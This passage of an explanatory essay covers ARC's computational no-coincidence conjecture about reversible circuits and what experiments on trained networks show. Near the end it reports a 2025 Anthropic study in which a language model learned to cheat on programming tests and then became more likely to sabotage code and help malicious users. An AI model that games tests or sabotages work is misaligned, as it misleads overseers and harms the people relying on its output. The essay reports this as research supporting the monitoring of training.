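ARC's programme assumes that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, for example, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why.

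ARC makes the idea precise using reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If C behaved like a random rearrangement of all the 30-bit strings, each of these inputs would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. The chance of there being none would be about 10^-445.

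Some circuits do have this property for a simple reason. If C flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always leads to an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, and that it is short enough to write down. More exactly, there is a verifier V that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
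- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

ARC first considered a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But V could have checked that by trying a few random inputs, without any advice. Sampling doesn't help with the new property, since a circuit might lack it because of a few inputs that sampling would miss.

The 99% lets ARC's V accept some circuits wrongly, so its advice can be a good reason without being a proof. If V could never accept a circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the unlikely claim that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This makes the conjecture easier to use but riskier to believe, since refuting a stronger version would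 count against the original.

Refuting the conjecture would require showing that, for every possible V, some circuits have the property for no reason that V can recognise. Building circuits with a fast method that provably gives them the property would not be enough, because the advice could then be the method, its random seed and the proof, and V could repeat the construction and check that it produces the same circuit. The circuits would have to come from something else, such as an exhaustive search that takes far longer than V is allowed to run.

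A counterexample would hurt ARC's programme because a trained network is also surprising. It scores far better than a random network, and ARC wants to explain why. If some regularities in circuits have no short explanation, a network's performance might not have one either. ARC says that a refutation might cause it to lose faith that networks are explainable and to change direction, unless the conjecture failed only because of its wording.

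The connection is looser than this suggests, though. The conjecture covers every circuit, including those no feasible process would produce, while "train and explain" concerns only trained networks. A counterexample found by exhaustive search might therefore not refute "train and explain". A proof of the conjecture would show that explanations exist, but not that anyone can find them in time. ARC doesn't expect such a proof. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance.

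### What trained systems add

The limit h/a, the time bound for Levin's search and the undecidability of what a returned program will do are all proved, but none of them shows how often a search that people run in practice returns a program they can't predict. The case that such searches steer towards hard cases rests on informal arguments by Christiano and by Hubinger and his co-authors, and ARC's reply rests on conjectures. Experiments on trained networks provide some evidence about both the arguments and the conjectures.

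In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had programmed it to plan. They found that its internal numbers represented where it would later push the boxes, and that changing these numbers changed what it did. Its plans also improved when it had extra time before moving. This supports the claim that a search, in this case training, can produce a program that itself searches, at least in a game that rewards planning. It isn't evidence for hidden aims, since the network was planning how to solve the puzzle it was trained to solve.

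Another experiment from 2025 suggests that selection can produce tendencies that the criterion doesn't measure. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more likely to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had rewarded. The researchers deliberately created the conditions for cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how common the effect is. It does give some support to the case for monitoring training, because the other bad behaviour rose sharply when the model learned to cheat.

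There is less evidence that explanations can keep up with training. In ARC's unfinished work on networks with a single wide hidden layer, the explanation is a set of tables describing the function the network computes, and ARC believes that E can learn these tables during gradient descent. Getting an estimate from the tables requires summing an infinite series, and in 2025 ARC could do that by brute force only when the hidden layer was enormously wide compared with the input.
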